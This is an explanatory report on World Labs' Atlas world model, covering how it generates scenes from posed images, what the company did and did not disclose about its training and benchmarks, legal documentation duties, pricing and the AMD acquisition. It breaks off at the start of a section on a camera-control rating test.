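# Disclosure gaps in World Labs' Atlas launch and its in-house benchmarks

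## World Labs, Atlas and what the model does

World Labs is an American company that develops world models, which are AI models that generate or predict views or states of an environment. Its models work mainly with images, video and 3D scenes. The newest, Atlas, turns a few photographs and a set of camera positions into new pictures, video or 3D geometry of a scene. World Labs announced Atlas on 1 September 2026 and opened it to the public on 12 November. Rubloff pointed out in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that every performance figure in the announcement was the company's own measurement. Readers' ability to check those figures therefore depends heavily on what World Labs chose to publish.

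### The company and its earlier models

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li launched World Labs in February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs debuts Atlas* (2026). She had earlier directed Stanford University's AI Lab. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) identifies her as the company's chief executive and the creator of ImageNet, the labelled photo collection that drove much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s. She calls the company's goal "spatial intelligence", roughly the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space.

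Another co-founder, Ben Mildenhall, co-created NeRF (neural radiance fields), a 2020 method for novel view synthesis, which means producing a picture of a scene from a position where no camera stood. The original NeRF method trains a small neural network on photographs of a single scene, usually dozens of them, until the network can return the colour and density of any point in that scene. Each new scene needs a new network. Atlas addresses the same problem with one large model, which World Labs trained on a broad mix of data. A user then supplies a handful of photographs of a new place.

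SiliconANGLE put World Labs' total funding at $1.2 billion. Most of it came from a $1 billion round that World Labs (2026) announced in February 2026, with the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia among the investors. In July the company bought the robotics firm SceniX, and World Labs (2026) described robotics as where spatial intelligence "becomes physical". AMD has since agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*.

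Two releases from the autumn of 2025 lead up to Atlas. The first, on 16 October, was a research preview of RTFM (Real-Time Frame Model), which generates video while the user steers the camera. It runs on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and builds no 3D model of the scene. According to World Labs' *RTFM* (2025), it stores each frame with a camera pose, meaning the camera's position and direction, plus its lens parameters where these are given. When the user moves, the system retrieves only the stored frames from nearby positions and generates the next view from those. World Labs calls this "context juggling". It keeps the computation needed for each new frame from growing with the number of earlier frames, and it lets a user turn away from a room and find the same room on turning back.

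Marble, the second, became available to everyone on 12 November 2025, exactly a year before Atlas. It produces 3D worlds from text, images, video or rough 3D layouts, and users can export them as video, triangle meshes or 3D Gaussian splats. A splat scene consists of many small semi-transparent blobs, each with its own position, shape and colour, which a computer can render quickly from any viewpoint. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) describes splats as the highest-fidelity format for Marble worlds. World Labs released a programming interface for Marble in January 2026.

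Like RTFM, Atlas generates frames from posed images, and like Marble, it can output splats. According to Rubloff, the main technical difference from RTFM is that Atlas works directly on depth maps as well as flat images. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026), a post about a real-time version of Atlas, describes Atlas as much larger than RTFM and trained on orders of magnitude more data. It adds that RTFM mainly filled in views between existing ones, whereas Atlas can start a scene from one image or a text caption.

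### What goes in and what comes out

Atlas operates on text, images, camera poses and depth maps. The launch post, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), treats a video as a sequence of images, and every image or depth map comes with a pose.

Atlas stands apart mainly for its native camera input, which means that it accepts camera poses directly as numbers. A pose consists of three numbers for where the camera stands and three for which way it faces, plus the lens parameters. A sequence of poses forms a camera path, which the video is meant to follow. With a model that takes only text, the user has to write something like "pan left, then rise slowly", which doesn't specify how far, how fast or around what point.

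A depth map is an image in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. Depth and pose together fix a point in space. If a camera stands at position c, with orientation R and lens matrix K, then a pixel (u, v) with depth d along the viewing axis shows the point

X = c + d · R · K⁻¹ · (u, v, 1)ᵀ

K⁻¹ converts the pixel into a direction in the camera's coordinates, R converts that direction into the scene's coordinates, and d sets how far along it the point lies. Doing this for every pixel produces a point map, a prediction that assigns each image pixel a point in 3D space. Points from many images, merged in one coordinate system, make a point cloud. World Labs measured the quality of point maps in one of its two benchmarks.

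Atlas produces single images, 360-degree panoramas, and video of up to one minute at 1440p (frames 1,440 pixels high). It also produces depth, which is the basis for point clouds and splats. A point cloud has holes wherever no pixel landed, so Atlas fills them and converts the cloud into a splat scene that an ordinary device can render.

How much of a scene Atlas invents depends on the input. World Labs illustrated this with an aerial view of a country house. From one ground-level photo of the garden, Atlas rendered the garden correctly and made up everything around it. With a second photo, it also rendered the cottage next door correctly. The whole view matched the real site only after a third photo, of the main house, was added. The company says that two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction and that the model can use more than a hundred. For Stanford's Main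 Quad, it used between two and twenty-five.

An evaluator can compare the model's output with measurements of the real scene only where photographs cover it. If the model has invented the back of a building from a picture of the front, there is no right answer, so the evaluator has to check something else, such as whether the camera moved as instructed. One of World Labs' two benchmarks uses 3D measurements to test the first kind of output, and the other uses human raters to test the second.

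The company also showed two uses that involve time. In one, staff filmed a moving scene with three to five phones or action cameras, and Atlas froze a moment and showed it from positions where nobody had stood. In the other, for robotics, Atlas reconstructed two large spaces from 24 frames of phone video each, then generated the colour and depth images that a simulated robot's cameras would record as the robot moved through each space. Robot actions are not among the four data types, so something else has to choose the robot's moves.

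### How the model generates a scene

World Labs describes Atlas as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". Each word in the phrase names a known technique.

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It processes a sequence of elements, using a mechanism called attention to compute each new element from the relevant parts of the others. Multimodal means the elements can be of different kinds, here the four listed above. Autoregressive means the model generates its outputs one at a time, each based on what comes before it in the sequence. The next element is a fragment of a word in a language model, but it can be a whole image or depth map in Atlas.

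Diffusion is the method by which Atlas produces that element. The model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. World Labs names the variant, rectified flow, without giving equations. In its standard form, training mixes a real image x with noise ε in varying proportions,

xₜ = (1 − t) · x + t · ε, with t between 0 and 1,

and the network learns to predict the difference ε − x, which is the direction from the image to the noise. To generate, the system begins at t = 1 with pure noise and takes small steps the opposite way. More steps generally give a better picture and take longer, which is one of the levers for making a fast version of such a model. Atlas does all this on a compressed representation of the image, not on the raw pixels.

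World Labs presents the spatial context as Atlas's new feature. The context Atlas works from is a collection of images, each with a place and a direction in 3D space, whereas a language model works from text in order.

Suppose a user has a photograph of a kitchen and another of a library in a different building. The user assigns the two photos poses some metres apart, then draws a camera path from the kitchen to the library. To make the first frame, Atlas starts from noise and denoises it into an image that fits both photographs, their poses and the new frame's pose. That frame can then be added to the context for the next one. Near the start, the output is mostly kitchen. Halfway along, neither photograph shows what should be there, so the model has to generate a plausible connection. In World Labs' own examples of this kind, it generated doorways, hallways and nooks. Moving the library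 photo further away should produce a longer passage, and the user never has to describe the passage.

Atlas does not have to generate frames in the order of the path. For the single-photo scenes in its real-time demo, World Labs first had Atlas generate additional viewpoints around the scene and put these into the context. The model had therefore largely determined the space before a user walked through it.

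### Technical and commercial disclosure

Most people first learn about a new model from its developer, and how much of the developer's account they can check depends on two kinds of disclosure.

Technical disclosure covers how the developer built and tested the model. It usually takes the form of a paper, sometimes with code, and a model card, which is a document stating a model's intended uses, training data, test results and limits. Rubloff noted that World Labs published none of these with the launch post. Test results need particular care because they are nearly always relative. "Outperforms" means that the model did better than a baseline, an existing model the developer compares it with, and a poor choice of baseline or an unfavourable setup for it can make any new model look good. Results also apply to a particular checkpoint, one saved set of a model's trained weights, and a model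 may have several. The real-time Atlas demo runs a variant that World Labs optimised heavily for speed, so it may not match the scores in the launch post.

Commercial disclosure covers who can use the model, how they get access and what they pay. Customers need this information to plan. It also matters for the evidence, because outsiders need access to run their own tests. SiliconANGLE wrote at the launch that the real test would come with wider availability, when users could try to replicate the company's results. On 1 September only "select partners" had access, and World Labs did not name them or give a date for general release.

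Access to a model and a paper about it can each make up for some of what the other lacks. An outsider with access to Atlas can give it a camera path and see whether the video follows it, even without a paper. But access doesn't show what was in the training data, and without knowing that, it is hard to rule out that the model was trained on the test scenes. With a paper but no access, readers can examine the method but have to take the numbers on trust.

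The order of events also affects what anyone could have known at launch. World Labs' dated index of posts, *Research & Insights*, and Foroudian (2026), *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation*, both date the general release to 12 November. All dates below are in 2026.

- 18 August: date of a warning about benchmark contamination (test material in a model's training data) in VGGT-Ω, a baseline from May.
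- 1 September: World Labs announces Atlas and begins early access for selected partners.
- 28 September: World Labs announces that it is joining AMD.
- 5 November: World Labs releases Frameboy, a browser demo of Atlas in real time.
- 12 November: World Labs opens Atlas to everyone, with web tools and a developer interface.

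## What World Labs published about how Atlas was built, and what it withheld

The launch post of 1 September is still the fullest technical account of Atlas on World Labs' website. It describes what kind of model Atlas is and which methods it draws on, but not its size, its training data or how much computation the training took. The table covers ten items that AI developers often disclose, using the launch post and what World Labs had added by late November.

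| Item | What World Labs published | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Model family, diffusion variant, data types, use of posed images as context | Layer design, method for feeding in camera poses, image compressor |
| Parameter count | "Much larger" than RTFM | Any number |
| Training compute | That it rose over a series of models | Any number, the hardware, the training time |
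| Training data | "A large diverse corpus of multimodal data" | Sources, amounts, licences, dates, share of synthetic data |
| Code | Nothing | Code for training, running and scoring the model |
| Weights | Nothing; access is through web tools and a developer interface | The weights |
| Paper | Nothing with the launch | Equations, full results, tests that remove one component at a time |
| Model card | Nothing with the launch | Intended uses, data summary, limits |
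| Safety testing | Nothing specific to Atlas | Which risks the company tested for, and how |
| Known limits | A few remarks in the post, more in a public forum | A list, or failure rates |

### Architecture, size and data

World Labs is most open about Atlas's architecture, though it gives little detail beyond the model family. It writes that its goals required departing from the standard designs of both language models and video models, but doesn't explain what it changed.

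The most technical passage in the post lists methods from both fields, including KV-caching and diffusion distillation. KV-caching stores intermediate results for the earlier elements of a sequence so that the system need not compute them again. Diffusion distillation trains a model to reach a good picture in fewer denoising steps. But World Labs writes only that Atlas "can" use such methods, so it is unclear which ones the company used.

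The most interesting omission is how camera poses enter the network, because native camera input is what sets Atlas apart. In its post, World Labs says only that every image and depth map is "conditioned on an explicit camera pose". Among other methods, researchers can attach to every pixel the line of sight from the camera through it, or build the relative position of two cameras into the attention mechanism, so that the network works directly with how each image relates to the others. The choice can affect what happens when a user shifts the whole scene to a new origin or supplies distances in feet instead of metres.

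The only public hint about Atlas's size is the comparison with RTFM, which is little help in estimating it. RTFM runs on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory in its standard version. At two bytes per parameter, RTFM can have at most about 40 billion parameters, and it probably has far fewer, since the chip must hold other data too. This limit doesn't set a minimum size for Atlas. If RTFM has only 2 billion parameters, a much larger model could still be small by the standards of 2026.

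Size, data and compute are connected. For a standard transformer, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of elements the model processes in training (for an image model, patches of the compressed image) and C is the number of arithmetic operations. Any two of these give a rough value for the third. World Labs published none of them, so nobody outside can estimate the cost of training. More importantly for the benchmarks, nobody can tell whether Atlas beats smaller specialist models because of its design or because it had far more computation behind it.

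World Labs describes the training data in seven words. The Frameboy post compares it with RTFM's data but gives no amount for either model and no unit of measurement.

A fuller description would tell users where Atlas's training depth maps came from. Few photographs come with a correct distance for every pixel. A developer can record depth with laser scanners or phone sensors, estimate it with another AI model, or render it from computer-made 3D scenes. Scanners often leave gaps on glass, and estimated depth inherits the other model's mistakes. Rendered depth is exact, but the scenes tend to look cleaner than real ones. Someone reconstructing a glass-walled lobby would want to know which of these sources Atlas learned from.

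johnsutor (2026) posted the announcement to the technology forum Hacker News on launch day. A commenter there who claimed to be a World Labs customer wrote that a seller of 3D models for AI had named the company as a client in a webinar. This is hearsay, and nobody from World Labs confirmed or denied it in the thread.

Customer uploads are another possible source of training data. The January version of World Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026), which predates Atlas, allows the company to train its models on user content. Free users cannot revoke that permission, subject to applicable law, while paying users can opt out only of future training. World Labs did not say in the launch post whether it used photographs uploaded to Marble to train Atlas.

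### Known limits and safety testing

Besides the invented regions, the only caveat in World Labs' launch post is that image generation is not Atlas's main purpose. A co-founder posting as "jcjohns" and the Atlas project lead, posting as "keunhong", added a good deal more in the discussion that johnsutor started.

The co-founder wrote that Atlas "can handle some scene motion" and that the company plans to improve this. Photographs of the same place need to overlap so that their poses can be worked out. World Labs had described the one-minute video in the launch post as using a small number of reference images. It used seven unrelated images, which staff positioned by hand. The project lead added that Atlas, like language and video models, has a limited context length, but gave no figure.

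When asked how long Atlas takes to produce its output, the co-founder gave no time and said it depends on the number of denoising steps, the size of the context, the resolution and the hardware. World Labs partly answered the question in November, when it said the real-time variant streams up to 15 frames per second from cloud GPUs. The company contrasted this with waits of "tens of seconds or even multiple minutes" for a video.

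Forum users also reported problems. One pointed to dominoes that appear and vanish in a demo clip. Another found that a drum set and a vending machine looked like flat cut-outs when viewed on the site. Neither got a reply. These single observations don't establish how often Atlas fails, and neither do the company's answers in the thread. A customer who signed up in November would have to know the thread existed to find those answers.

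The launch post contains nothing about safety testing. World Labs states in one general sentence of the January terms that it follows AI risk management practices "consistent with industry standards", but the terms include no tests or results.

One hazard of Atlas is that it places invented details in pictures that otherwise match a real place. A commenter on the forum worried that police and prosecutors would show juries convincing but entirely fabricated "crime scene recreation" videos. The co-founder had explained in the same thread that Atlas can also run without inventing anything, predicting depth only for the pixels in the input photographs. That mode would suit an investigator much better. A model card could warn against unsuitable uses and explain how to distinguish the photographed parts of a scene from the generated ones.

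### The scaling claim

World Labs writes that it trained a series of models "of increasing size and training compute", and that "each new level of compute unlocked new model capabilities". It is confident that future models will improve "dramatically" in the same way. The post has no chart of these improvements, and no figures for how many models were in the series, how large they were or how much compute each one took. Nor does World Labs name any capability in the post that a smaller model lacked. It already expected gains from scaling before Atlas, and in October 2025 described RTFM as "well-suited for scaling".

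A scaling plot normally has training compute on the horizontal axis and some measure of error on the vertical axis, with one point per model. For language models, the points often lie close to a power law,

L(C) = L∞ + a · C⁻ᵇ

Here L(C) is the error of a model trained with compute C, and L∞ is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. The constant a sets the scale of the removable part, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Plotted against C on logarithmic axes, L(C) − L∞ is a straight line with slope −b.

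How much a model "improves with compute" depends almost entirely on b. Ten times the compute cuts the removable error by about 11% if b is 0.05 and by about half if b is 0.3. A company could truthfully report improvement in both cases, but an investor or a customer planning for next year's model would draw very different conclusions.

The plot counts as evidence only if every model is scored on the same test, using material that none of them saw in training. The points should span at least a couple of orders of magnitude, because almost any curve looks straight over a short stretch. The architecture and the mix of data should stay fixed, or the developer should state what changed. This last condition matters a lot here because World Labs trained its series "over the course of development", when a team is usually also cleaning its data, fixing its code and revising its design. If a later and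 larger model does better, compute may be only part of the reason. The plot would be most persuasive if the developer fitted the curve to the small models, predicted the largest model's score before training it, and then published both the prediction and the result.

Capabilities described as "unlocked" may also have improved steadily, because a steady gain can look like a sudden one. Suppose a 60-frame video counts as a success only if every frame is right, and errors in different frames are independent. A model that gets each frame right 95% of the time succeeds on about 5% of videos. At 99% per frame it succeeds on 55%, and at 99.9% on 94%. Someone watching the finished videos would see a new ability appear, even though the per-frame error rate had fallen gradually. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the per-frame rate helps much in predicting how the next model will perform.

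The claim is plausible, because generative models of many kinds have improved with compute and World Labs has presumably seen its own scaling curves. But outsiders can't reproduce those curves without access to the smaller models in the series, and the company's home page offers only Atlas. Comparing Atlas with RTFM wouldn't settle the question either, because the two differ in data and in the use of depth maps as well as in size.

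### What Atlas does in the robotics demonstrations

The launch post shows robots navigating through a space and robots handling objects, but the public material supports a smaller role for Atlas in this work than readers might assume.

For navigation, it is fairly clear that Atlas supplies the space and the camera images, while World Labs' staff simulate the robot and choose its paths.

World Labs is vaguer about manipulation, or handling objects. It says Atlas "aids in building" a simulation that also captures how objects move and interact. The accompanying clips show rigid, articulated and deformable objects, such as blocks, hinged boxes and cables. World Labs doesn't identify in the post what else contributes to the simulation, or how much.

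World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), posted five weeks earlier, likely contains the answer. It describes an engine that came to the company with SceniX and uses a method called real-to-sim-to-real. Staff record a robot, its sensors, the objects and demonstrations of a task, then rebuild all of it as an interactive simulation. They check the simulation by running the same sequence of robot movements in it and in reality and comparing what happens to the objects. They then vary the lighting, clutter, physics and starting positions, train a policy (the program that chooses the robot's moves) inside the simulation, and run it on a physical robot.

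The July results are impressive as described. The policies had no real-world training data, and in five tasks, including plugging in cables and transferring test tubes, robots worked for an hour without human intervention. In a separate test, a two-armed robot passed a cube from one hand to the other. The team ran each checkpoint of a policy through 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, with the cube outside the range of training positions in half of each set. Policies that did better in simulation also did better on the hardware. With 50 real trials per condition, a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so these trials can distinguish good policies from bad ones but not two with similar success rates. The launch post has no comparable trial counts for its robotics clips.

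None of this text mentions Atlas. World Labs published it on 28 July, a week after SceniX joined, so most of the work must have been done while SceniX was a separate company. The post mentions environments "generated by world models" as one ingredient, and an early version of Atlas could conceivably have been one of those models.

| Step | What the public material supports |
| --- | --- |
| Reconstructing the space | Atlas, in the launch post |
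| Generating what the robot's cameras record | Atlas, in the launch post |
| Modelling weight, friction, joints and contact | The SceniX engine, in July; Atlas's part is unclear |
| Varying objects, lighting and robot motion | The SceniX engine, in July; Atlas's part is unclear |
| Training the policy | The SceniX engine |
| Predicting which policies will work on real robots | The SceniX engine |

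World Labs sorts world models into renderers, which output views; simulators, which predict how a world responds to actions; and planners, which choose actions. In the thread johnsutor started, the World Labs co-founder placed Atlas "somewhere between renderer and simulator" and wrote that it doesn't currently predict actions to drive a robot. It can help train another model to do that.

World Labs could measure Atlas's contribution by building the same manipulation task twice, once with a scene from Atlas and once with an ordinary 3D scan, and comparing how the resulting policies perform on a real robot. Without such a comparison, the hour-long runs are evidence about the SceniX engine but not about Atlas.

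### What appeared in November

World Labs could have filled these gaps with its releases of 5 and 12 November. The Frameboy post gave the frame rate and a comparison with RTFM. World Labs didn't say how it made the real-time variant fast, which could be through distillation, a smaller network, lower numerical precision or some mixture. Five days after the general release, Foroudian still described the architecture in the terms used in September, without the model size or training data, and listed the lack of transparent performance metrics among the product's drawbacks.

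World Labs' index of posts, up to and including the release announcement of 12 November, contains no title that looks like a technical report, a model card or a training-data statement. In mid-November, the footer of its home page linked to terms of service, a privacy policy and a security page, but to no such document. A paper on a preprint site or a document inside the developer pages might not appear in those places, but if one existed, World Labs was not directing visitors to it. The company does publish engineering detail for other products. In April it released a "technical deep dive" into Spark 2.0, its system for streaming splat scenes over the web.

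### What the law asks for

California's AB 2013, a 2024 law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation on their websites, including a high-level summary of the training datasets, before they make a system publicly available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

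On a plain reading, the law covers Atlas, which generates synthetic images and video. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or aircraft operation, and national-security systems available only to federal bodies. The duty may not have applied on 1 September, because an early-access programme for selected partners is arguably not "publicly available". It would have applied by 12 November at the latest, and possibly from 5 November, when World Labs put a version of Atlas in a public browser demo.

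The seven words in the launch post would supply little of such a summary. But the law only requires the documentation to be on the developer's website, not in a blog post or linked from the footer, so World Labs could have met the duty on a page that its home page and index don't link to.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has placed duties on providers of new general-purpose AI models offered in the EU. Whether Atlas counts as one depends partly on how much compute its training used, which World Labs has not disclosed. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Atlas makes images from text, and given World Labs' funding, its training very probably passed the threshold. An H100 working at around 40% of its rated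 speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a thousand of them would pass it in roughly three days. However, the guidelines allow exceptions for models that can perform only a narrow range of tasks, and World Labs might argue that Atlas qualifies because it is built for scenes and cameras.

Even if the Act covers Atlas, World Labs could lawfully keep private much of what the launch post omits. A provider must keep technical documentation, including the architecture, parameter count and training compute, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. It must also give certain information to businesses that build on the model, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The main document it must publish is a summary of the training content, using a template from the Commission.

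World Labs' January terms require users to follow the Act where it applies to them and prohibit uses that would make the services a "high-risk" system. These clauses don't address the company's own duties as a provider, and they predate Atlas by more than seven months.

### The case for saying little

World Labs had sensible reasons for restraint in September, since it was announcing a preview for selected partners, who could try the model themselves. The post is still unusually detailed for a product announcement. In it, World Labs places Atlas within a recognisable class of models, breaks the 3D results down by dataset, and concedes that better prompts might have helped some rival video models. The co-founder then spent nearly four hours answering questions on a public forum, sometimes in more technical depth than the post.

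There are also commercial reasons to withhold these details. A well-funded competitor would probably most like to copy Atlas's data recipe and its method for feeding in camera poses. Publishing a list of data sources can also attract copyright claims, even when the developer believes it used the data lawfully.

These arguments are good reasons to withhold the parameter count and the details of the architecture, but they are much weaker for the other omissions. World Labs could publish a scaling plot with compute in relative units, showing models at 1, 4 and 16 times the compute of the smallest, without revealing anything about its budget. A list of known failures or the scripts that calculate benchmark scores would give competitors little that they couldn't discover by using Atlas for an afternoon. The argument based on the preview stopped applying on 12 November, when World Labs opened the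 model to everyone.

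## Price, partners and access from September to November 2026

On 1 September, ordinary customers could not buy Atlas. World Labs offered an application form for early access, which Rubloff shared with readers, but gave no price, partner names or release date. It said Atlas would power future versions of Marble, so Marble customers could apply or wait for an upgrade.

Developers who already paid for the World API, the company's programming interface, couldn't use Atlas through it either. The API's documentation listed only Marble models on the evening of the launch. In late October it still listed only Marble models, four in all, and the API rejected requests that named any other model.

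### What buyers and testers could not work out

By contrast, World Labs has published prices for Marble. In July, its *Pricing* listed 1,250 API credits per dollar and 1,500 credits, or $1.20, for a standard Marble world. Starting from text or an ordinary photo adds 80 credits. Marble 1.1 Plus costs more for larger worlds, so World Labs also published the median ($1.28), mean ($1.71) and maximum ($2.48) cost of completed requests. A studio that wanted 200 of these worlds could budget about $340 and be fairly sure of staying under $500.

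Nobody outside the early-access programme could do that sum for Atlas. Buyers didn't know whether World Labs would charge by the clip, the frame or the minute of computing time, or whether a one-minute video would cost fifty cents or fifty dollars.

Outside testers also lacked a price and a start date, which made it hard to plan the many outputs needed to repeat a benchmark. A worse problem was that access was by application, so World Labs would have decided who ran the test. A good result from an evaluator the company picked is weaker evidence than the same result from someone who signed up and paid.

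The partners' names would also have helped, because a buyer could have asked a partner how many attempts a usable clip took or which kinds of scene went wrong. The names alone would have indicated whether the early users were film studios, architects or robotics firms. World Labs has no general policy of keeping customers anonymous, since its *Announcing the World API*, from January, named a company called Fenestra as a user. Some Atlas partners may have asked for confidentiality, which would be normal for a studio working on an unreleased film.

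### The AMD deal

Four weeks after the launch, with Atlas still in early access, World Labs announced that it was joining AMD. Lilly (2026) reports in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* that the $8.2 billion purchase is the second-largest in AMD's history. AMD agreed to pay entirely in its own shares. According to Oreskovic, Li would become an executive vice president and AMD's chief scientist, reporting to chief executive Lisa Su, and the World Labs team would move with her. The companies didn't give the number of employees.

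AMD was buying a company it had already invested in during February's funding round. The design-software maker Autodesk put $200 million into the same round, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). Li also described Su as an early investor.

Li said the two companies had also had a technical partnership since 2025, which covered both training models and running them efficiently on AMD's chips. *Investing in World Labs* (2026), a March post by AMD's venture arm, also lists help with bringing products to market. AMD was therefore a shareholder, technical partner and commercial ally of World Labs before it became the owner, and it had money at stake when it praised World Labs' models, both before and after the deal. World Labs has not said whether AMD was also one of the early-access partners.

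The terms that Oreskovic reported leave out what AMD plans to do with Atlas, which matters most to someone deciding whether to build on it. Gibson (2026) reported in *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* that AMD said it wanted researchers who would help it design hardware, software and systems around the needs of new AI models. That is a good reason for a chipmaker to buy a research lab, but it doesn't commit AMD to selling 3D tools to architects. The general release six weeks later is some reassurance, since a company is unlikely to open a paid service that it plans to close soon.

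AMD had expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approval. It announced completion on 16 November, as EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026) reported. By then, the link for job applicants on World Labs' home page led to AMD's careers site.

### The general release and its tools

World Labs opened Atlas to everyone on 12 November, four days before the deal closed. In its index of posts, World Labs describes the release as a way to generate and reconstruct worlds and bring them "into your own workflows". New users could choose among four web tools, and developers got an API for calling Atlas from their own software.

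Viewfinder is the most direct way to use the model. The Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿) tried it for *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (2026). The user uploads a photograph, which appears as a picture frame in an empty 3D space, then moves a virtual camera to a new position and presses a button. About a minute later, Atlas returns the view from there. The camera has to move, not just turn on the spot, because the system needs a shift in viewpoint to estimate depth. Each new view is added to a strip at the bottom of the screen. Once there are enough, the user can turn them into a splat scene, which takes about 15 minutes, or into a video along a camera path.

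Viewfinder accepts up to 64 inputs, but World Labs said at the launch that Atlas could use more than a hundred images. Customers may therefore be unable to reproduce the largest reconstructions with Viewfinder.

With Chisel, an AI agent builds a rough layout of the walls and furniture from simple 3D shapes, and Atlas then renders the scene in a chosen style. 爱范儿 entered a one-sentence description of an alley in the hill city of Chongqing on a stormy night. The system made a reference image in about a minute. The agent then spent roughly half an hour on the geometry, during which it found and repaired a light-rail pier hanging 8.25 metres above the ground. Atlas then rendered the alley from 12 camera positions in one go.

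The agent in this test ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, so a misplaced staircase might come from Gemini, while a smeared shop sign more likely comes from Atlas. Anyone judging Atlas from Chisel scenes has to separate these errors, which is a good reason to use Viewfinder for testing.

The other two web tools process finished scenes. Relight changes the lighting of a splat scene and adds shadows, and Splats to Mesh converts the splats into a textured surface that game engines can use. World Labs also provides integrations for the 3D program Blender and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Mildenhall said the idea behind the agent tools is that an agent can easily build rough geometry and Atlas supplies the detailed picture, which would still be hard to produce with code alone.

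### What Atlas costs

World Labs charges for Atlas in credits. 爱范儿 listed the main rates on 13 November, the day after the release. The dollar columns in the table are estimates, because World Labs' public pricing page does not list a dollar price for an Atlas credit.

| Item | Credits | Cost at 1,250 credits per dollar | Cost at 1,000 credits per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free allowance for a new user | 10,000 | $8.00 | $10.00 |
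| One Viewfinder frame | 50 | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| One set of Chisel renders | 160 | $0.13 | $0.16 |
| One million output tokens from Chisel's agent | 10,000 | $8.00 | $10.00 |
| One full splat scene | 5,000 | $4.00 | $5.00 |

The first conversion uses the World API rate, which World Labs still quoted in late November on a pricing page that covered only Marble. That rate may not apply to Atlas, because World Labs already has separate credits for Marble's web application and API, and customers can't spend web application credits on the API. Atlas credits could easily be a third kind with its own price.

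The second conversion is inferred from prices that Foroudian repeated on 17 November but could not confirm. Unnamed independent sources put a full splat at $5 and real-time exploration at $0.50 a minute. If a full splat costs both $5 and 5,000 credits, a dollar buys 1,000 credits. Foroudian found no complete price list on the company's official site and advised businesses to check the rates shown inside the platform. Registered users can therefore see prices, but someone comparing products from the outside can't easily find them.

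A user who starts with one photo of a living room, renders ten more views in Viewfinder and then orders a full splat scene would spend 5,500 credits, or between $4.40 and $5.50. Each view costs 50 credits and the splat costs 5,000, so the number of extra views hardly affects the bill. The free allowance covers the whole job and leaves 4,500 credits, not quite enough for a second splat. A standard Marble world costs $1.20 to generate through the API, and exporting its splats is free. On these figures, an Atlas splat costs about three to four times as much, although a Marble world invented from one prompt is a poor substitute for a reconstruction of a real room.

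A video is harder to price because the word "frame" is misleading. In ordinary use, a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. At 50 credits each, it would cost 12,000 credits, more than two full splats and more than the entire free allowance. But that isn't what the charge covers. In 爱范儿's test, 50 credits paid for one still image, which the user ordered by pressing the render button. These stills come before the video, so the cost of a clip is better written as

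cost = 50 · k + V

where k is the number of stills the user orders and V is the separate charge for turning them into a video. With five stills, the first part comes to 250 credits, or 20 to 25 cents. 爱范儿 gave no figure for V but counted video generation among the larger expenses.

The reported but unconfirmed price of $0.50 a minute for real-time use is also evidence against a charge of 50 credits for every frame of video. At 15 frames per second, the top speed World Labs gave for its real-time variant, a minute contains 900 frames, which would cost $45 at five cents each, or 90 times the reported price. The real-time variant is faster and presumably cheaper to run, but a gap that large would be odd if both prices were for the same kind of frame. Any registered user could find V by making one short clip and checking how far the credit balance falls.

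In Chisel, the 12 views of the Chongqing alley cost about 13 credits each, roughly a quarter of the price of a Viewfinder frame. However, World Labs also charges for the agent's output, and just 16,000 output tokens (fragments of text or code) cost 160 credits, about as much as all 12 views. An agent that plans, builds and corrects a scene for half an hour probably produces more than that. Most of the bill for a new Chisel scene may therefore come from the agent's Google model rather than the Atlas renders.

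### Partners, regions and billing after the release

The general release made the early-access list less important, since anyone can now try Atlas, but by mid-November World Labs still hadn't named the partners in its news index or on its home page. The home page advertised case studies and a community showcase, whose projects it described as built with Marble. A named Atlas partner would still help a buyer, because months of production work can reveal problems that a free trial won't.

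It is also unclear where Atlas is fully available. Signing up requires a phone number, and a mainland Chinese number worked for 爱范儿, but the site told its readers to select the United States or Canada as their region so that the later steps would work properly. This suggests a regional restriction, though it is unclear which countries it affects or what fails there. Neither the World Labs home page nor its Marble pricing page lists supported countries. Hobbyists in China may not mind giving a false location, but a company there would have good reason not to build a product on such an account.

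Prepaid credits may not cap what developers spend on Atlas. World Labs warns on its Marble pricing page that a request can start when the balance is low and cost more than the customer has left. The company bills the difference after the end of the month, even if the customer has turned off automatic top-ups. In the July version of the page, World Labs said only that the interface would refuse requests from an account without credits. If the newer rule also applies to Atlas, where a single splat costs thousands of credits, a tester who leaves a large batch running overnight could owe considerably more than the prepaid amount.

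## The camera-control test with human raters

World Labs' main evidence that Atlas follows a camera path better than other AI video generators is a pairwise preference test, in which raters saw two videos and chose the one that better followed the intended path. Raters preferred Atlas to all five rivals, by three to one in the closest comparison. However, World Labs gave Atlas each path as numbers and described it to the rivals in words, so the test can't show how much of Atlas's lead comes from the clearer instructions.

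### How the test worked

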